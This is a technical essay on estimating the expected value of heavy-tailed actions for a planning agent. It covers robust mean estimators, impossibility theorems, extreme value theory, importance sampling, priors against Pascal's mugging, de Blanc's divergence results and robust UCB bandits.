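| Estimator | Estimate with no jackpot | Estimate with one jackpot | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Median-of-means, 37 blocks | 0 | 0 | 121,000 |
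| Trimmed mean, 6 points off each end | 0 | 0 | 457,000 |
| Winsorized mean, split sample | 0 | 0 | 329,000 |
| Catoni's estimator | 0 | 19,500 | 32,600 |
| Lee and Valiant's estimator | 0 | 0 | about 30,000, leaving out the factor that tends to 1 |

With median-of-means, one jackpot raises the average of a single block to 3.7 million, but the median of the block averages stays at 0. The trimmed mean deletes the jackpot along with five zeros. Lee and Valiant's estimator can discard ⅓ log(100), or about 1.5, rollouts. Only the jackpot differs from the estimator's first guess of 0, so the estimator discards all of it.

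Catoni's estimator keeps some of the jackpot's contribution. The figures in the table use a failure probability of 0.005 in each direction, which sets the scale at about 31 million. On that scale the jackpot is 32.5 units from zero, and the influence function reduces this to about 6.3. Dividing by the 10,000 rollouts and converting back into payoff gives a contribution of roughly 19,500.

All of these guarantees hold, since B's true mean is 1,000 and every estimate in the table is within its margin of that. But "0, give or take 121,000" is also correct for actions A and C, whose means are 1 and −1,000, so the guarantee doesn't help the planner rank the three actions.

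An estimator could also return any number when the sample contains a jackpot and still meet its specification on B. At least one jackpot appears in 0.995% of samples, slightly less than the 1% in which the estimator is allowed to fail.

The estimators that return 0 do well by the usual measure, average squared error. Always answering 0 gives a typical error of 1,000, while the sample mean's is 10,000. An error of 1,000 is only a thousandth of one standard deviation (σ), but it is also B's entire value.

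To guarantee a margin of 500, enough to place B clearly above A, median-of-means needs about 590 million rollouts and Catoni's estimator needs about 42 million. By Chebyshev's inequality, the sample mean needs 400 million. Robust estimators have better guarantees than the sample mean only when δ is small, and one in a hundred isn't small enough to offset the constant of 32 in the median-of-means bound.

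These guarantees cover every distribution with B's variance. On B itself, the sample mean comes within 500 of the true mean with 99% probability after about 27 million rollouts, which yield about 27 jackpots. Median-of-means does worse here. Its estimate stays at 0 until more than half of its 37 blocks contain a jackpot, which typically takes about 26 million rollouts. Just before that point, the planner has seen about 25 jackpots and its sample mean is usually within about 20% of the true mean, but its median-of-means estimate is more likely than not still 0.

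### Why no estimator can do better

*Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) shows that a cleverer formula can't solve this problem, using a pair of distributions shaped like B and C. One takes the value c with probability p, the other takes the value −c with probability p, and both are otherwise 0. Their means are pc and −pc, and they have the same variance.

In the proof, both actions use the same random numbers, so their jackpots fall on the same rollouts. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ there are no jackpots, in which case the two samples are identical and any estimator must give the same answer for both. The means are 2pc apart, so that answer misses at least one of them by pc or more. The probabilities of missing by that much for the two actions therefore add up to at least (1 − p)ⁿ, and one of them must be at least half of that.

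With 10,000 rollouts, B and C produce identical samples 99% of the time. Any estimator must therefore miss one of the two means by at least 1,000 in at least 49.5% of samples. An estimator that returned 1,000 for a run of zeros would get B exactly right but miss C by 2,000.

A different pair gives the general limit. In this pair, p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 2δ, so p is roughly log(1/(2δ))/n, and c is set to give the required variance. The gap pc is then of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n), the same order as the margins of the sub-Gaussian estimators. With 10,000 rollouts, δ = 0.01 and σ equal to a million, one member of the pair gains about 51 million and the other loses about 51 million, each with a probability of about one in 2,600, so their means are 19,800 and −19,800. No estimator can therefore guarantee a margin below 19,800 in this setting, and Catoni's estimator guarantees 32,600.

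Van Parys and Zwart find that the distributions behind their exact limits need at most three possible payoffs. Even a simple action, one that usually does nothing and occasionally has an enormous effect, can therefore bring a planner up against the bound.

### When the planner knows nothing about the tail

The two-point limit takes σ as given. A planner with no bound on σ or on anything else about the tail is worse off, as Bahadur and Savage (1956) showed in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Their theorem concerns confidence intervals, ranges computed from the data that must contain the true mean with some minimum probability, say 99%.

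*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a short modern version. Suppose payoffs can be arbitrarily large in both directions, and a method's intervals contain the mean at least 99% of the time for every distribution with a finite mean. Then, whatever the true distribution, the method's interval must contain any given number at least 99% of the time, so its expected length is infinite.

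The proof starts with any distribution and any number y above its mean. Mixing in a tiny probability of a large enough payoff produces a distribution whose mean is exactly y. The method has to cover y when the data come from this mixture. But if the added probability is small enough, n rollouts of the mixture almost always look exactly like n rollouts of the original distribution, so the method also has to cover y there. For a y below the mean, the same argument works with an enormous loss.

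This problem affects even action A if the planner has to learn A's payoff by trying it. Ten thousand rollouts might all yield 1. But an action that yields 1 except for a 10⁻¹² chance of yielding 10¹⁸ has a mean of about a million, and it would also produce 10,000 ones with probability 99.999999%. A method that is valid for every distribution therefore can't rule out a mean of a million, or of a trillion, from these rollouts.

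The appendix to *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) contains a proof with an example very similar to action B. For a sample of n zeros and any target mean m, the proof constructs an action that pays 0 with probability a^(1/n), so that all n rollouts are 0 with probability a. It then sets the other payoff so that the mean equals m. With n = 10,000, a = 0.99 and m = 1,000, the action pays about 995 million with a probability of about one in a million. Making that payoff a million times larger raises the mean to a billion.

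Real software still returns finite intervals. The textbook 95% interval is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the spread of the sample. When all of B's rollouts are 0, the spread is also 0 and the interval is the single point 0. The interval can contain B's true mean only if a rollout hits the jackpot, which happens about 1% of the time. For any one action with finite variance, the coverage approaches 95% as the rollouts accumulate. But no number of rollouts is enough for every action, because the jackpot can always be made rarer and larger. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) gives the general result that any method that always returns a bounded interval for the mean has a guaranteed confidence level of zero.

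The theorem is compatible with the sub-Gaussian guarantees because those bound the error as a multiple of σ, which the planner may not know. Catoni calls such bounds unobservable. Estimating σ from the same data runs into the same problem, because the estimate depends on the tail of the squared payoffs. Catoni can estimate σ given an upper limit on the kurtosis (the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by σ⁴). B's kurtosis is about a million, and with that as the limit, his simplest condition for 99% confidence requires nearly 200 million rollouts.

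If payoffs can't be negative, the planner can still put a useful lower bound on the mean, for example by counting how often the payoff exceeds some threshold. A useful upper bound is impossible, as Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. The same result applies to losses when the signs are reversed. If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, no number of harmless rollouts can guarantee an upper bound on an action's expected loss.

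So any finite bound in the impossible direction depends on an assumption that doesn't come from the rollouts. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists the kinds that existing methods use: a known upper limit on the payoff, a variance parameter, or a condition on the tail. The assumption must also be fairly tight to be useful. If a planner knew only that B's payoffs lie between 0 and 10⁹, Hoeffding's inequality would give it a 99% margin of about 16 million after 10,000 rollouts.

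(The median escapes all of this. A planner can get a valid interval for it from the ranks of the sampled payoffs alone, with no assumption about the tail. That is possible because moving a millionth of the probability to an enormous payoff barely affects the median.)

### The score depends on the confidence parameter

In the running example, the choice of δ made little difference because the sample contained almost nothing to discount. Suppose instead that the planner has ten million rollouts of B and has seen ten jackpots, the expected number. Here are its scores for two values of δ.

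| Estimator | δ = 0.01 | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Catoni's estimator | 913 | 836 |
| Lee and Valiant's estimator | 846 | 539 |
| Trimmed mean | 400 | 0 |
| Median-of-means | 0 | 0 |

Both columns use the same data, but the trimmed mean deletes six of the ten jackpots at δ = 0.01 and all ten at δ = 10⁻⁶.

This can change which action a planner chooses, because a planner that scores more actions needs a smaller δ for each. To keep the overall chance of a miss at 1%, it can use δ = 0.01 with one uncertain action but would use δ = 10⁻⁶ with 10,000. Under Lee and Valiant's estimator, B beats a sure payoff of 700 when those are the only two options. If the planner adds 9,999 other uncertain actions, B loses to the same sure payoff, even if all the added actions are worthless.

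Devroye and colleagues prove that no single estimator is accurate at every confidence level when the variance is known only to be finite. Lugosi and Mendelson give a simplified proof using two actions whose payoffs are Poisson-distributed counts. Over the whole sample, the payoffs total 1 on average for the quiet action and some large number c for the busy one.

Suppose the total is exactly c. Given the total, Poisson counts are distributed over the rollouts in the same way under both actions, so the rest of the sample doesn't help tell them apart. For the busy action this total is ordinary, and an estimator that is accurate at a modest confidence level has to return something near c/n. For the quiet action this total is very unlikely, but if δ is smaller than its probability, an estimator with failure probability at most δ must be accurate here too, so it has to return something near 1/n.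 Its permitted error grows as δ shrinks, but only as the square root of log(1/δ), which is too slow to cover the distance between 1/n and c/n when c is large. The same sample therefore requires different estimates at the two confidence levels.

With extra knowledge about the distribution, a planner can use one estimator for many confidence levels. According to Devroye and colleagues, if the planner knows the standard deviation σ to within a constant factor, one estimator can serve every failure probability δ down to an exponentially small value, though the error margin grows in proportion to that factor. This fails if the factor can be arbitrarily large. Knowing that the distribution is symmetric or that its kurtosis is bounded is also enough. Oliveira and colleagues show that a single amount of trimming can cover a range of confidence levels if some moment of order above 2 is bounded.

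The planner can also use a scale that depends on σ and n but not on δ, which Catoni gives for his estimator. The margin then grows with log(1/δ) instead of its square root. With 10,000 rollouts, it rises from 0.033σ to 0.045σ at 99% confidence, and from 0.054σ to 0.11σ at one failure in a million. That seems a modest increase to accept for a score that doesn't change with the number of options, although the planner still needs σ.

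### What "robust" means here

These estimators are robust in the sense that a few rollouts can't move the estimate far. This is a sensible way to guard against bad luck and faulty data, but it doesn't protect the planner from rare events in the world. When those events are large losses, it can make the planner underestimate the risk by limiting the influence of the few rollouts that contain them.

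In a version of action C where the disaster, −10⁹, has a probability of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the expected value is −100,000. In 10,000 rollouts, the planner sees at least one disaster 63% of the time. The sample mean then drops to −100,000 or lower, and the planner prefers A. Median-of-means with 37 blocks returns 0 in practically every sample, whether or not it contains disasters, and the trimmed mean also returns 0 unless the sample contains at least seven. Discarding the −10⁹ is right if it came from a glitch in the simulator, but if it was real, the planner has discarded its only evidence of the danger. The median-of-means guarantee still holds in that case, because σ is now about 10 million and the margin is therefore about 1.2 million, well above the error of 100,000.

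## Where knowledge of the tail can come from

Ten thousand rollouts provide almost no information about one-in-a-million outcomes, so a planner whose decisions depend on them needs another source of knowledge. It can assume that the tail continues the pattern of the largest payoffs it has seen. It can use a simulator that lets it produce the rare outcomes on purpose. Or it can start from a prior, which is a set of beliefs about how large payoffs usually are that it holds before seeing the data.

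### Extrapolating from the largest payoffs

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its main tools is a theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan about payoffs above a high threshold. For a large class of distributions, the amount by which these payoffs exceed the threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the chance of an excess larger than w is

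(1 + ξw/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β is the scale and ξ is the shape, which equals 1 divided by the tail index. The moment of order p exists only if ξ is below 1/p (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015, *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*). The variance is therefore finite only if ξ is below 1/2, and the mean only if ξ is below 1. When the mean excess is finite, it equals β/(1 − ξ).

This lets a planner estimate two numbers from its largest payoffs and then calculate what the whole tail contributes, including payoffs much larger than any it has seen. But the result is very sensitive to ξ when ξ is close to 1. If the true ξ is 0.8 and the planner has 100 payoffs above the threshold, its estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.18. An estimate one standard error too low gives a mean excess of 2.6β, one that is one standard error too high gives 50β, and a slightly higher estimate gives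 infinity.

Even so, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb recommends this kind of extrapolation over averaging the data. Take a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.1. Its mean is 11, but 93% of payoffs are smaller, and the average of 1,000 payoffs is typically about 6. A planner that knows the distribution is Pareto can instead estimate the tail index a and put it into the formula for the mean, a/(a − 1). From samples of 1,000 payoffs, about two thirds of its estimates fall between 8 and 16.

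The sample mean improves very slowly with more data. Taleb calculates that it takes 737 observations from a one-tailed distribution with a tail index of 1.5 to match the stability of an average of 30 normally distributed observations. With an index of 1.25, it takes about 1.9 million.

Taleb also attacks robust estimation under the heading "Robust statistics is not robust". He argues that a measure that barely changes after an extreme event may be stable only because it is uninformative, and that Winsorizing distorts the expectation. He does agree that one should check whether an outlier is real or the result of a clerical error or computer glitch.

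This charge is fair when the tail is very heavy. As the last section showed, Winsorizing the top 0.1% of a Pareto distribution with index 1.1 removes about half of its mean. The charge is less convincing when the variance is finite, because the share that Lugosi and Mendelson remove shrinks as the sample grows, and their margin already includes the resulting bias. Taleb would probably reject that defense, since he thinks the variance of a heavy-tailed quantity is unusable even when it exists. But his own method depends on a stronger assumption than finite variance, namely that the unseen part of the tail has the same shape as the part in the data.

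Action B (10⁹ with probability 10⁻⁶, otherwise 0) violates that assumption. A sample of 10,000 zeros has no pattern to extrapolate. If B's ordinary payoffs varied a little, the planner could fit a curve to the largest of them, but the curve would not predict the jackpot. Extrapolation works better for events like floods, where a catastrophe is a larger version of a common event. Taleb's example is someone who builds levees to withstand the worst flood on record, forgetting that this flood must have broken an earlier record.

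Taleb recognizes that a heavy tail can stay hidden until a single extreme event reveals it, as happened with Argentina's stock market on August 12, 2019. When no reliable estimator is available, he advises avoiding the risk unless the possible loss is limited.

### The shadow mean

A fitted shape of 1 or more implies an infinite mean, which must be wrong if there is a limit on how large the outcome can be. A war can't kill more people than are alive, for example. Taleb and Cirillo combine the heavy-tailed fit with such a ceiling. For a quantity Y between a minimum L and a ceiling H, they define

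Z = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L))

If the ceiling H is very large, Z is almost the same as Y until Y gets near H, where Z goes to infinity. One can therefore fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the tail of Z, even if that distribution has an infinite mean, and then convert it back into a distribution for Y. The mean of Y is finite, and Taleb and Cirillo call it the shadow mean because it isn't immediately visible from the data.

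*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the method to pandemic deaths, where the raw data suggest a distribution that might have no finite moments. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies it to wars. For wars with at least 145,000 deaths, the shadow standard deviation is about 308 million deaths, three times the sample standard deviation.

The planner has to supply the ceiling H, and when ξ is above 1 the shadow mean depends heavily on it, growing roughly in proportion to H^(1−1/ξ). At ξ = 2, raising the ceiling a hundredfold multiplies the shadow mean by ten. This is a small problem for war deaths, where the ceiling is the world's population and demographers know it quite accurately, but a large one for a planner that measures outcomes in utility and doesn't know how good or bad they can get.

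### Simulating the jackpot on purpose

If the planner controls the random draws in its simulator, it can use importance sampling to make rare outcomes occur more often. Each rare outcome then gets less weight to compensate. The weight is the outcome's true probability divided by its probability in the altered simulation.

For action B, the planner can make the jackpot occur in half of the rollouts. The weight is then 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, so each jackpot counts as 2,000 and every other rollout counts as 0. The average is still 1,000, but the standard deviation of one rollout falls from a million to 1,000. With 100 rollouts, the estimate is 1,000 plus or minus 100. Ordinary sampling needs about 100 million rollouts for the same accuracy.

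The planner doesn't need the jackpot's overall probability in advance. Suppose B yields the jackpot only if six independent events all happen, each with probability 0.1. The planner can raise each probability to 0.9 and multiply the resulting weights. The jackpot then occurs in 53% of rollouts and counts as about 1,882 each time, so the average is again 1,000.

But the planner needs to know how the jackpot comes about, and the simulator must have the odds right. If the true probability is 10⁻⁷, the estimate is ten times too high, and the calculated margin of 100 doesn't reflect this error. The planner can also miss a rare outcome that it didn't think to look for. Suppose B also has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10⁹ through some unrelated process, so that its true mean is 0. Making the jackpot more common doesn't make this loss more common, so a hundred rollouts will almost certainly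 not include it, and the estimate will still be 1,000 plus or minus 100.

If the simulator is right, importance sampling nearly solves the estimation problem, and the planner picks B over the sure payoff of 1 almost every time. Robust estimators no longer prevent this choice. The weighted payoffs are 0 and 2,000 in roughly equal numbers, so there are no outliers to discount, and a trimmed mean or Catoni's estimator also returns about 1,000. Robust estimators are therefore an unreliable safeguard for anyone who thinks B is a foolish gamble, because the protection disappears as simulators improve.

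### Shrinking estimates toward a prior

A planner may also know something about what actions are usually worth. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities, argued for using such knowledge in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). His example is a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars, which should rank below an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. The same rule would give the new restaurant 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

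Karnofsky's model for charities uses normal distributions. Suppose the true values of actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of t, and an estimate X has an error with a standard deviation of s. By Bayes' rule, the expected value of the action given the estimate is

X t²/(t² + s²)

A precise estimate keeps nearly all of its value, and one with s = t loses half. Karnofsky then considers Pascal's mugger, whose claim is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X. He sets s = X and t = 1, which makes the formula X/(X² + 1), just under 1/X for large claims. A claim of 10 is then worth 0.099, and a claim of 1,000 only 0.001. The adjusted value falls because doubling a large claim doubles the top of the fraction but roughly quadruples the bottom. If the error grew only as the square root of X, the value would approach 1.

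The philosopher Toby Ord commented that Karnofsky was really criticizing a way of calculating expected value, and that people should still maximize expected value when it is calculated correctly. Ord also said that a normal or log-normal prior is wrong for the mugger.

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* takes this objection further. Under a normal prior, the probability density ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10²² times lower than at the mean, so the prior practically rules out extreme values before any evidence arrives. The essay also warns against double counting. If the person who made an estimate has already allowed for how rare large effects are, adjusting the estimate again makes it too low.

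The essay doesn't dispute that estimates need some shrinkage, and gives an example that doesn't use normal distributions. A charity's return is 0 with probability 0.4999, 1 with probability 0.5, and 100 with probability 0.0001, so its expected return is 0.51. An analyst who studies the charity has a 50% chance of finding the true return, and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. If the analyst reports 100, the expected return rises only to 0.54.

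A power-law prior, such as the Pareto distribution, shrinks large claims much less than a normal prior does, because each doubling of a value makes it less likely by the same factor, while under a normal prior that factor grows with each doubling. The table below compares a normal prior (mean 0, t = 1) with a Pareto prior (minimum 1, tail index 1.5) when the error in each claim is a fifth of the claim's size.

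| Claim | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, Pareto prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | about 770 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000025 | about 220 |

In the last row, the Pareto planner assigns a probability of about 1 in 4,000 to the true value being near a million, but that possibility accounts for nearly all of the adjusted value of 220. For larger claims, the adjusted value falls back toward 3, the mean of the prior, but its distance from 3 shrinks only in proportion to 1/√X. With a tail index below 1, the adjusted value would grow without limit, even if the error were as large as the claim. Priors that depend only on the length of a hypothesis's program have even heavier tails, because short programs can describe enormous numbers.

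So shrinkage stops the mugger only if the planner already believes that very large values are extremely rare. Even for ordinary charities, a lot depends on the prior. David Barry, another commenter, started with an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that this was better than about 95% of charities. The midpoint of the prior is then about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. Karnofsky thinks people usually do better with an intuitive prior than with a formula, but someone who programs a planner has to write the prior down.

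### Making great influence improbable

One proposal makes the prior probability of having a given amount of influence inversely proportional to that amount. Yudkowsky discusses this "leverage penalty" in *Pascal's Muggle*, a 2013 post, and credits the reasoning behind it to the economist Robin Hanson. If the fates of N people depend on one person's choice, only a few people can be in that person's position, so someone picked at random has roughly a 1/N chance of being in it. Multiplying this chance by N lives gives about one life, however large N is, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

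Evidence can still raise the expected value. If the mugger does something that is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth, such as opening a fiery gap in the sky, the expected number of lives saved rises to about a billion. Evidence can also make it reasonable to believe in very large stakes. Yudkowsky guesses that the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the prior probability of being among the early humans who determine its fate is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, which is little compared with the million or so bits per second that human eyes take in.

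But for numbers like 3↑↑↑3, no possible experience would be strong enough evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory data can favor one hypothesis over another by at most 10^(10²⁶) to one, so a person with this prior would remain certain that the mugger was lying no matter what the mugger did. He also imagines a physicist who rejects a simple theory that fits all the data because it implies that our descendants could create a googolplex (10^(10¹⁰⁰)) of people, which would give us too much influence.

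The person who sees the sky open also behaves oddly, paying the five dollars while remaining almost certain that it will do no good. Yudkowsky is uneasy about this, and says that in that situation he would conclude his prior had been wrong, even though a perfect Bayesian never would.

The penalty also isn't quite steep enough. If the chance of saving N lives is 1/N for every N, each possibility adds one expected life and the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines this penalty with the usual complexity penalty, which makes the total finite.

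Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, show how a mugger might exploit a similar prior. Their Pascal thinks a promise of x days of bliss has a probability of 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) of being kept, so no promise is worth his wallet. The mugger replies that his boss has arranged for 2ˣ others to make the same promise silently. Pascal had given a promise of x days a probability of 1/2ˣ of being made, and the extra muggers cancel this factor. The expected value is now a sum of infinitely many terms that approach a positive constant, so it is infinite even if Pascal gives the story about the boss only one chance in 10¹⁸.

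Pascal can fix the sum by making the probability fall exponentially with x, but Hiller and Hasan's mugger objects that this is ad hoc, since Pascal's only reason for it is to keep his wallet. Hiller and Hasan instead suggest that other, unmentioned muggers might reward Pascal just as generously for refusing. If these possibilities are symmetric, he can discount the mugger's offer. This solution is open to Yudkowsky's worry that the possibilities would have to cancel exactly. Even if they did beforehand, he adds, hearing the mugger promise to save people would upset the balance slightly.

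The leverage argument also needs a way to pick someone at random from everyone who exists. *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* points out that the universe might be infinite and much the same everywhere, in which case there may be no natural way to do this.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends priors that penalize large utilities, because it seems obvious that refusing the mugger is not irrational. But the post concedes that a planner with such a prior would still take some long shots, and that evidence might persuade it that its actions have large effects. For Action B, for example, a 1/N penalty would give a payoff of 10⁹ a prior probability of about 10⁻⁹. Evidence a thousand times more likely if B works as described than if it doesn't would raise this to 10⁻⁶, and the expected value would again be 1,000.

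### De Blanc's theorems

For some planners, the expected value doesn't exist. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves this under four assumptions for an agent that chooses an input to an unknown environment and cares about the output.

1. The environment is a function from natural numbers to natural numbers, and the agent knows its output for a finite set of inputs.
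2. The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that gives an output for every input and agrees with the known results.
3. Each of these functions has a positive probability, which is at least as large as some computable function of its program's number in a standard list of all programs. The probabilities themselves don't have to be computable.
4. Utility is a function of the output. Its absolute value is never less than that of some computable function that is itself unbounded.

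It follows that for every untried input, the sum of probability times utility over all the hypotheses fails to converge.

The proof uses the fact that simple programs can produce very large numbers. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the chosen input, ignoring programs that never finish. For any computable function f, B(n) is larger than f(n) for infinitely many n. For each program that produces a record output, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that matches all the known data and whose utility is at least that large in absolute value. By the third assumption, the probabilities of these hypotheses can't shrink faster than some computable function, so for infinitely many of them the absolute utility is larger than 1 divided by the probability. The expected utility sum therefore has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it can't converge.

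*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and perceives repeatedly. The hypotheses now include every computable rule that determines the next perception from the actions so far, and their probabilities again have a positive, computable lower bound. Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of perceptions and must be "computably unbounded from above". This means that a program can compute, for some finite beginnings of the sequence, a minimum utility that holds however the sequence continues, and that these minimums have no upper limit. The condition must hold among sequences that begin with what the agent has already perceived.

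Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility is computably unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is always undefined. Learning more doesn't help, because the hypotheses in the proof predict everything the agent has seen so far, and Bayes' rule never lowers the probability of such a hypothesis.

Such an agent cannot supply the moment bound that a robust estimator requires. The average absolute utility is infinite, and so is the average of |X − c|^p for any p ≥ 1 and any number c used in place of the missing mean. Median-of-means would still return a number from a finite sample of possible outcomes, but there would be no mean for it to estimate.

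A real planner can consider only finitely many hypotheses, so its expected utilities are finite. But if its prior and utility function satisfy de Blanc's assumptions, they depend on where it stops, because there are always more hypotheses that would each change the total by at least 1. The planner's preferences might therefore reverse when it gets a faster computer, even if it learns nothing new about the world.

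De Blanc suggests several responses. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses. Its utility could depend on something other than its perceptions, and then the theorem no longer applies, but the sum may still diverge. An uncomputable utility function can be unbounded and still have a finite expected value, as when the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. De Blanc thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest answer.

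Yudkowsky's combined penalty keeps expected utility finite by breaking the third assumption. If the probability of the nth hypothesis is at most 2⁻ⁿ divided by the size of its utility, each term in the sum has size at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the total is finite. De Blanc's theorem implies that these probabilities can't have a positive, computable lower bound that depends only on the program's number. The prior has to depend on the stakes as well as the hypothesis's complexity.

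## Robust estimates inside planning and learning algorithms

A planner with a moment bound from any source can put a margin of error around each action's score. Choosing the action with the highest score then adds another error.

### Choosing among noisy scores

The option with the highest estimate often ranks first partly because its estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the chosen option should therefore be worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a planner that picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate grows to about 2.0 with 30 options and about 3.2 with 1,000.

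Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their table, the disappointment with three options is 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart.

The highest of n errors can grow faster with n when the errors are heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tails that fall off like exp(−x^θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The highest of n such errors can grow like (log n)^(1/θ), compared with √(log n) for normal errors. For a one-sided distribution with θ = 1/2, the highest of 30 draws averages about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 averages about 12.5.

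Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian shrinkage toward a prior. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate forecast for the winner or a good choice of winner. Subtracting 0.85 from all three scores in the first example makes the forecast right on average but doesn't change which option wins.

High-confidence estimates also protect a planner that chooses the action with the highest score. If every score is within a given margin of the action's true value, the chosen action's true value is at most one margin below its score and at most two margins below the best action's true value. With K actions, limiting each score's probability of falling outside the margin to δ/K keeps the probability that any score does so to at most δ.

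Robust estimators allow such small failure probabilities without making the error margin too wide. If the planner evaluates a million actions instead of one at 99% overall confidence, a sub-Gaussian margin doubles, while Chebyshev's margin for the sample mean grows a thousandfold.

### Robust UCB

Giving every action the same number of trials wastes most of them on bad actions. Bubeck and colleagues' algorithm, robust UCB (upper confidence bound), instead chooses the next action after each payoff. It does the following in round t.

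1. For each action, estimate the mean from its s payoffs so far, using a robust estimator with a failure probability of 1/t².
2. Add a bonus equal to the estimator's margin, v^(1/(1+ε)) × (c log(t²)/s)^(ε/(1+ε)). Here v is the moment bound, 1 + ε is the power it applies to, and c is a constant that depends on the estimator.
3. Try the action with the highest total.

An untried action has an infinite bonus, so the agent tries each action at least once. After that, an action's bonus shrinks when the agent tries it and slowly grows while the agent tries others.

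An inferior action can win a round in three ways. The best action's total may have fallen below its true mean, or the inferior action's estimate may be too high by more than the bonus, but the estimator's guarantee makes both of these rare. The usual reason is that the inferior action has had too few trials, so its bonus still makes up for the gap between its mean and the best mean. This stops after a number of trials of order v^(1/ε) log n/gap^((1+ε)/ε), where n is the total number of rounds. Each such trial costs the gap, so each inferior action adds regret of order

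(v/gap)^(1/ε) log n

When the variance is finite (ε = 1), this regret grows with n no faster than the regret for bounded payoffs, a result Bubeck and colleagues found remarkable. With heavier tails, regret rises much faster as the gap shrinks. Halving the gap doubles the regret at ε = 1, quadruples it at ε = 0.5 and multiplies it by 1,024 at ε = 0.1.

The same scheme fails with the sample mean. Chebyshev's margin at a failure probability of 1/t² is σt/√s, which is at least σ√t even if the agent has chosen the same action in every round. The bonuses therefore keep growing and soon outweigh the estimates.

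Bubeck and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve the order of these bounds. Their hardest case is a pair of actions much like B (10⁹ with probability 10⁻⁶, otherwise 0). Both actions yield the same large reward on rare occasions, but one yields it slightly more often.

### What the moment bound decides

The agent has to supply v, and for long shots this number determines nearly everything it does.

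Suppose the agent knows that action A pays 1 and is learning about one other action, D, which always pays 0. It uses the version of robust UCB built on Catoni's estimator, whose bonus is √(8v log t/s). D's payoffs are the same as B's until B pays its jackpot. The agent keeps trying D until the bonus drops below 1.

| Moment bound v | Trials of D before the agent first prefers A | Chance that B would have paid out by then |
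|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0.003% |
| 10⁴ | 1.1 million | 67% |
| 10⁸ | 19 billion | practically 100% |
| 10¹² | 270 trillion | practically 100% |

B's variance is about 10¹², so an agent that can't rule out actions like B has to use the bonus in the table's last row for its confidence bounds to be valid. After 10,000 trials of D that all pay zero, the agent's bonus for D is still about 86,000, compared with A's sure payoff of 1. At a million trials a second, the agent would take more than eight years to stop choosing D.

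This wastes only computing time if the trials are simulated, but it can be disastrous if they are real, because the variance is the same whether the rare outcome is good or bad. With v = 10¹², the agent would try action C (−10⁹ with probability 10⁻⁶) about 150 million times before settling on A, and the −10⁹ outcome would occur about 150 times.

If the agent assumes v = 1 and the other action really is B, then in a million rounds it typically tries B about 110 times, sees only zeros, and collects a total reward of about a million instead of the billion it could expect from B. Even if the 110th trial returned 10⁹, Catoni's estimator with v = 1 would put B's mean at only about 0.7. The bonus would keep the agent trying B until it had seen roughly 160 more zeros, and then it would return to A.

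So v determines how the algorithm treats rare outcomes. A large v makes it keep trying options in case they pay a jackpot it has never seen, while a small v makes it ignore a jackpot it has just won. The algorithm's choices also depend on whether the margin is added or subtracted. With v = 10¹², a cautious agent that subtracted the margin would reject B, C and D after any realistic number of trials.

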